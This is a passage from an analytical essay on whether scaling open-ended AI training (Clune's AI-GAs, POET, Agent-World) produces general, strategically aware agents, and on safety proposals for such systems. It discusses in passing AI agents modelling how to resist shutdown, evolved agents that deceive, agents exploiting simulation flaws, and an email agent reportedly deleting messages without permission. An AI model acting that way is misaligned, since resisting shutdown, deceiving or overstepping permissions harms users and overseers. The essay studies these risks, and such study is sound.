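
Other systems handle some of the fixed parts differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. This could favour agents that score poorly themselves but lead to better ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and calls the results "fully open-ended". An editable procedure is not enough to justify that description, because an agent that can rewrite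 all its code may still run out of improvements that its language model can find.

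## Does scaling open-endedness yield more general and strategic agents?

An agent that edits its own code still depends on a language model, test problems and selection rules that people supplied. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed automating nearly all of this. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would search for network designs, learning methods and training environments, and eventually produce general AI, which Clune loosely defines as AI at least as smart as people.

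Clune contrasts this with a manual path, where researchers discover the parts of intelligence one by one and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He thinks the history of computer vision favours automation. Engineers spent decades designing features for programs to look for, such as edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features outperformed those programs.

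Clune argues for open-endedness because nobody knows which training environments would teach general intelligence, or in what order. Selecting directly for general intelligence doesn't help much, because a search that starts far from it gets no useful signal. Giving bacteria IQ tests and breeding the best performers wouldn't make them smarter, since they would all fail equally. Clune would instead let an algorithm keep generating environments along with agents that solve them, and he expects general AI to "emerge as a solution" to some of those environments.

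Clune adds that this approach has already worked once, when evolution produced the human mind. This shows that the approach can work, but not how likely it is to work, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did. We would see the same success even if evolution had stalled at microbes on a million other planets. Evolution also had a whole planet and about 4 billion years. Clune is betting that researchers can find the ingredients that mattered and reproduce them with far less computation. He thought this path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

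Extended to strategic agents, the argument needs four premises:

1. More computing power, larger networks and richer environments can keep postponing the plateau.
2. Continued novelty makes single agents abler, and doesn't merely add more specialists.
3. That ability extends to tasks outside the training space.
4. An agent with enough general ability can plan, and understands what it could gain from influence over its surroundings.

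The conclusion is less certain than any of the premises. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

### Necessary is not sufficient

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define superhuman AI as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any person could. People and societies keep making discoveries, so a system that surpassed them would have to keep making discoveries too.

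Even if this is right, an open-ended system won't necessarily become superhuman across a wide range of tasks. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which they count as open-ended but narrow. They say self-play of this kind can't by itself produce science that combines ideas from distant fields. Clune makes the same distinction with the example of an algorithm that invents new music forever but never produces general AI.

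Clune also points out that an AI-GA need not be open-ended. It could aim to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, and stop once it succeeded. This is compatible with Hughes and colleagues' claim, which is about the finished system, not the process that built it. Similarly, human technology would keep developing even if biological evolution, the process that produced humans, stopped.

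Their claim also depends on who is observing. They conclude that progress towards superhuman AI requires systems whose output people keep finding novel and learnable. But they say a system would stop being open-ended to people once its output became too complex for them to follow, and such a system might well be superhuman. So open-endedness to a human observer seems to be required only for superhuman AI that people can use and oversee.

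Hughes and colleagues also predict what will work, and that prediction needs its own evidence. They think combining foundation models with open-ended search is the fastest path to superhuman AI, and that only a few steps may remain before such models are open-ended.

### Postponing the plateau

Several systems went further when researchers relaxed a limit. POET kept producing solvable courses for longer when given a richer way to describe terrain, and Geb's creatures grew more complex when Channon raised the limits on both population and neurons.

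*Agent-World* (2026) compares language-model agents trained in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments on four tests of tool use, including database work and web search. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounted for about half of the total gain, and the database score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%.

The returns from adding environments probably fell. The sharpest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and the study describes the later gains as finer improvements in robustness. The early steps were proportionally larger, which may explain part of the difference, but the number of environments still almost quadrupled between 500 and 1,978. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, calls the "diminishing marginal utility" of simply adding more varied environments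 a key challenge.

These scores don't measure novelty, so they can't show whether a plateau has moved, but they do suggest that postponing one may come to require far more resources. Geb is a more extreme case, because its complexity grew only with the logarithm of the lower limit. If each postponement takes a thousand times more resources than the last, researchers may be unable to keep postponing the plateau, even if doing so is always possible in principle.

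Clune's answer is a better way of encoding environments. He calls an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can produce any possible learning environment, and suggests using a neural network as the generator, since some kinds of network can in theory compute anything a computer can. In an early trial, such a generator made training images for a second network that was learning to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. However, the researchers had chosen the task in advance and trained the generator to teach it, so the trial doesn't show that a generator could keep finding new things worth teaching.

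Clune concedes that an encoding this flexible may allow too many environments to search. He suggests restricting the generator to worlds with realistic physics. This would make the search easier but bring back a ceiling, though probably a very high one. Language models offer another compromise, because they can write almost any program but tend to propose the kinds of tasks people have already described.

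The first premise is therefore reasonable for any plateau whose cause researchers can identify. The claim that they can keep doing this indefinitely, at a cost anyone will pay, has much less support.

### Abler agents or more specialists

A system can keep producing new things forever without producing an agent that can do more than its predecessors. Hughes and colleagues describe what POET produces as "highly capable specialist agents". Clune expected a richer version to contain water worlds, desert worlds and mountain worlds, each with its own kinds of agent. He thought agents would often move between similar water worlds but never directly from a water world to a mountain world.

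POET's selection rule helps explain this. POET replaces a course's walker only with one that scores higher on that course. Suppose each of 20 courses has a specialist that scores 300 there and 100 on every other course, while a generalist scores 250 on all of them. The generalist would never replace a specialist. If POET instead compared walkers by their average score across all the courses, the generalist would win with 250, against 110 for each specialist.

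Natural evolution doesn't consistently favour general ability either. It may have produced about a trillion species of microbe, but only one species that builds computers. In Tierra, a simulation of evolving programs, a parasite prospered by losing its copying code and using its hosts' code instead. Even if the most capable agent in a population keeps improving, this may be only a passive trend, in which the range of abilities widens without selection favouring greater ability.

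Clune could reply that the argument needs only one general agent, however many specialists appear. He describes POET as pursuing many overlapping curricula at once, most of which can fail as long as a few succeed. This is a good reply to the claim that specialists make a generalist impossible, but it doesn't establish how many specialists a system must produce for each generalist, or that one would appear before computing power runs out.

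Training on many tasks can help a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares one training run on 16 robot tasks with 16 separate runs, using the same amount of collected data. The combined run achieved a similar improvement with 2.9 times fewer updates, presumably because some of what the policy learned on one task was useful on others. But the single-task experts still performed better. The researchers also set out to train a generalist, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search for novelty would produce one without that goal.

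The environment-scaling survey, by contrast, reports that as environments became more varied, no single training method could handle them all. But the best performance achievable with a suitable method for each environment kept rising.

Clune suggests adding explicit pressure for generalists, perhaps by rewarding agents for solving as many environments as possible. He would also reward the generator for environments that agents trained elsewhere learn faster than untrained agents do, so that different environments have something in common. Both ideas seem sensible. AdA, a single agent trained on a huge variety of tasks, became much more general than any of POET's walkers.

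But they also weaken the premise, because the generality would then come from a reward the designer chose. Zhu and Van Roy's definition doesn't remove the need for that choice, because the useful information it requires could all be of one kind.

### Tasks the generator could not have made

Researchers test whether an agent's ability extends beyond its training by giving it tasks it hasn't seen. AdA improved on most of its generated test tasks, but these came from the same generator as its training tasks, so they were new examples of a familiar kind. It failed the hand-written task that required tool use, which its training had hardly covered.

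Momennejad and Raileanu object to the reuse of whole skills in XLand as well as POET. They argue that both teach agents to handle variation within one environment or one family of generated games, but not to recombine what they know in a fundamentally different kind of world.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules. This definition helps distinguish between giving an agent more practice at the same tasks, new tasks under the same rules, and new rules. In chess, these might be more games, a set of endgame puzzles, and a variant in which the knight moves differently. The paper argues that agents need to train under new rules to adapt when rules, interfaces or feedback change.

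By this standard, POET mostly produced new tasks, because the walkers' bodies and the laws of motion never changed. XLand also changed the rules about what happens when objects touch, which may be one reason AdA generalised better. Other likely reasons are that AdA had a far larger network, a memory and much more training.

The *Agent-World* results are better evidence of generalization, because other researchers had written the tests. However, training and tests both involved calling software tools. The agent also started from a language model, so much of its general ability may have come from human text, with the environments mainly teaching it to apply what it knew.

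Older work without language models has mixed results. Clune reports that novelty search taught simulated robots general movement skills that carried over to new environments, but it didn't make them faster at adapting to new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents gained only a little on some new tasks and nothing on others.

Clune makes a larger bet that general AI could develop entirely in virtual worlds and then learn efficiently in ours. This would follow if the agent were already general enough to cope with the real world, but that is what he needs to show. More practically, he suggests giving the generator access to the Internet so that it can build tasks from real images, videos and textbook problems. This would make the training more relevant, but mainly by adding tasks people care about to the training space, not by extending the agent's ability beyond it.

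A fairer test would leave an entire kind of rule out of training. Researchers could train one agent in worlds with many different rules and another on the same number of tasks in worlds with few, then test both under the kind of rule that neither had encountered. If the first agent did clearly better, that would be good evidence that variety itself produces transfer, at least to those rules.

### What would reward long-range planning

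In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith distinguishes planning from strategic awareness. A system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if the model it plans with can also represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

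Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith's rough standard is whether a system could use its model to answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans, but it isn't strategically aware because its model covers only the Go board.

An environment favors agents that plan when actions have delayed consequences and situations vary too much for habits to work. If the same situation comes up millions of times, training can link it directly to the right response, and the agent needs no model of what will happen next.

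Hide-and-seek had the delay, because the hiders' preparations helped them only once the seekers could move. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the locking of boxes as an early example of a general tendency for agents to discover that controlling resources helps them, even though nobody rewarded it directly. This describes the behaviour reasonably well, but the agents had played tens of millions of games with the same few kinds of object, so they may have learned a habit of locking boxes without representing what the locks would achieve. We can't tell from watching them play whether they represented this.

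Some experiments have tested planning more directly. Clune describes recurrent networks, a type of network with a form of memory, that learn to handle new tasks without any change to their weights. On simple problems, they behaved as if they had built a model of the task and planned with it. In a standard test of this kind, an agent has two choices. Each usually leads to a different place but occasionally leads to the other one, where there may be a reward. If a choice leads to the less likely place and the agent finds a reward, an agent acting on habit repeats that choice, while a planner switches to the other choice because it usually leads there.

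Clune calls these tests imperfect, citing work by Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan. A sufficiently elaborate habit can produce the same pattern of choices as a plan. The test also requires planning only two steps ahead, so passing it is little evidence of long-range planning and no evidence of strategic awareness.

An agent can develop strategic awareness only in a world where there is power to gain. An obstacle course has no computers to acquire and nobody who might switch the walker off, so even a perfect walker would have no reason to model either. Social worlds come closer to meeting this condition. In the example of the herders who hire a guard for their pasture, each herder would benefit from predicting how the guard might use the position. Agents in such a world could learn a lot about influence over one another, but nothing about the people running the simulation.

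Carlsmith argues that generality and strategic awareness are connected because strategic awareness is close to a basic ability to understand what is going on and see the available ways of reaching a goal. An agent would hardly get far in running a company or a political campaign without it. This argument is convincing for agents that work with people and institutions, but much less so for agents whose generality is the ability to cross any terrain.

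Carlsmith himself urges caution about such inferences. People have often predicted that a machine will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks these predictions have a poor record. For instance, the self-driving cars he considered had little of the broad understanding of their situation that one might have expected them to need. He also notes that several systems could share the work of a chief executive. One could propose plans, another predict their effect on earnings, and a third judge whether they were legal. The combination would plan strategically without any single system needing to do so.

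### Carlsmith's argument without open-endedness

Very little of Carlsmith's argument depends on open-ended training. He expects strategically aware planners mainly because they would be useful, so people will have strong incentives to build them. He would be substantially reassured if such planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

He mentions open-ended training only as an example of a possible technique. He suggests that the best way to automate many tasks may be to train agents to have a broad picture of how the world works, then adapt them to each task. Such agents might, for example, come from training many agents together by reinforcement learning or something like evolution. He also allows that planning could develop unexpectedly inside a system trained to predict text.

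Developers built today's most capable agents differently, first training models on vast amounts of human data and then using reinforcement learning to improve how they act. Unlike a simulated obstacle course, human data describe governments, companies, computers and off switches. Carlsmith noted that training on large amounts of Internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation. He added that a system with good enough models of the world would count as strategically aware only if it used them in its plans, which is a separate question for each system.

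So a reader who expects every open-ended system to stall can still accept Carlsmith's argument in full. Showing that POET or Tierra would never produce a strategic agent would rule out one route he mentions, but it would not affect his main reason.

Open-ended methods may still affect how far current agents improve, because developers can use generated environments in the reinforcement-learning stage. If the gains in *Agent-World* continue at larger scales, the first three premises would also be relevant to current agents. But these agents would start with the broad knowledge that Clune hoped an open-ended process would produce from scratch.

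### Safety when the output keeps changing

Clune thought his approach was more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. An AI-GA might do little of interest for a long time and then improve suddenly once someone combined the right ingredients with enough computing power. He considered this unlikely soon and expected warning signs, but thought the first person to succeed might realise it only afterwards.

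He also worried about the values such a process would produce. Copying the competitive side of natural evolution might produce agents that deceive and fight because those traits helped them survive. If fierce competition were also the fastest route to general AI, somebody might choose it despite the risk. Evolution on Earth involved an enormous amount of animal suffering, and he was concerned that agents in a simulation complex enough to repeat its success might suffer too. He published anyway, partly because he thought society would be better prepared if it knew about this path.

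Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can predictably control a system whose purpose is to be creative. Hughes and colleagues add that an open-ended system often has no clear objective for a designer to correct, and that it is designed to produce output that becomes harder to predict. People can guide the system only if they understand its output, which gets harder as the output becomes more complex. Hughes and colleagues want such systems to point people to unexpected and important results, which they consider necessary for usefulness as well as safety. For example, a system exploring all of mathematics could otherwise end up producing mostly obscure theorems.

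Hughes and colleagues also expect problems when these systems act directly in the world, where an agent might pursue the wrong goal or exploit a flaw in its instructions. Society might have too little time to adapt to new inventions, and separate systems might interact in harmful ways even if each is safe alone.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that testing a system once before release isn't enough. They write h(A) for the harm an artifact A would cause and Mₜ for what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is then

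Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and the observer accepts an artifact if this is at most some threshold ε. Safety certification fails, in their terms, if one future artifact is below the threshold and a still later one is above it.

The formula doesn't quite capture their concern. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the observer already expects the later artifact to be dangerous and could stop the system in time. The more worrying case is an artifact that the observer expects to be safe but that turns out to be dangerous.

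Their argument from unpredictability has a similar gap, because unpredictability is dangerous only when the system can do something harmful. They argue that harm is hard to foresee because an open-ended system will always go on to produce less predictable artifacts, but a random walk also meets the formal definition of open-endedness and is harmless. The risk therefore depends at least as much on what the system has access to as on how novel its output is.

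Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They give examples but no proof, and the claim seems too strong as a universal rule. A better filter for faulty code, for instance, might make a system both safer and faster. In one of their examples, an email agent reportedly began deleting messages after it lost an instruction to ask first. This is a good reason to worry about long-running agents, but the agent failed because of its memory, not because it was producing anything new.

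Their practical proposals, which don't depend on these arguments, are to test throughout a run, use monitors that learn alongside the system, and set a budget for how much each artifact can differ from the last. The budget would deliberately slow novelty so that people could keep up.

They also consider the opposite view, that open-ended methods improve safety by finding attacks and unusual situations that human testers would miss. They accept this benefit but reply that the same methods can produce failures outside what the testers examined.

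### Would a stall make these systems safer?

If open-ended systems always stall, the risks from endless novelty should be smaller. Once the output stops changing, observers have time to understand it, and safety test results stay valid for longer. A stall would also make Clune's runaway process less likely, because that process would have to get past every plateau.

How much safety a stall provides depends on what the system can already do. AlphaGo would be harmless no matter where it stalled, because it can only play Go. An agent that could break into computer networks would still be dangerous even if it never learned anything else.

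A stall may also end without warning. In hide-and-seek, a long period without new strategies preceded box riding. To someone testing the system's safety during that period, it would have seemed to have finished changing, and they would have missed the simulation flaw that made box riding possible.

Hughes and colleagues list one kind of stall among the dangers. Two systems that are open-ended on their own might both stop being open-ended when they interact. If people had come to rely on them for discoveries, progress would stop, and society might then be unable to respond to new problems, including new safety problems.
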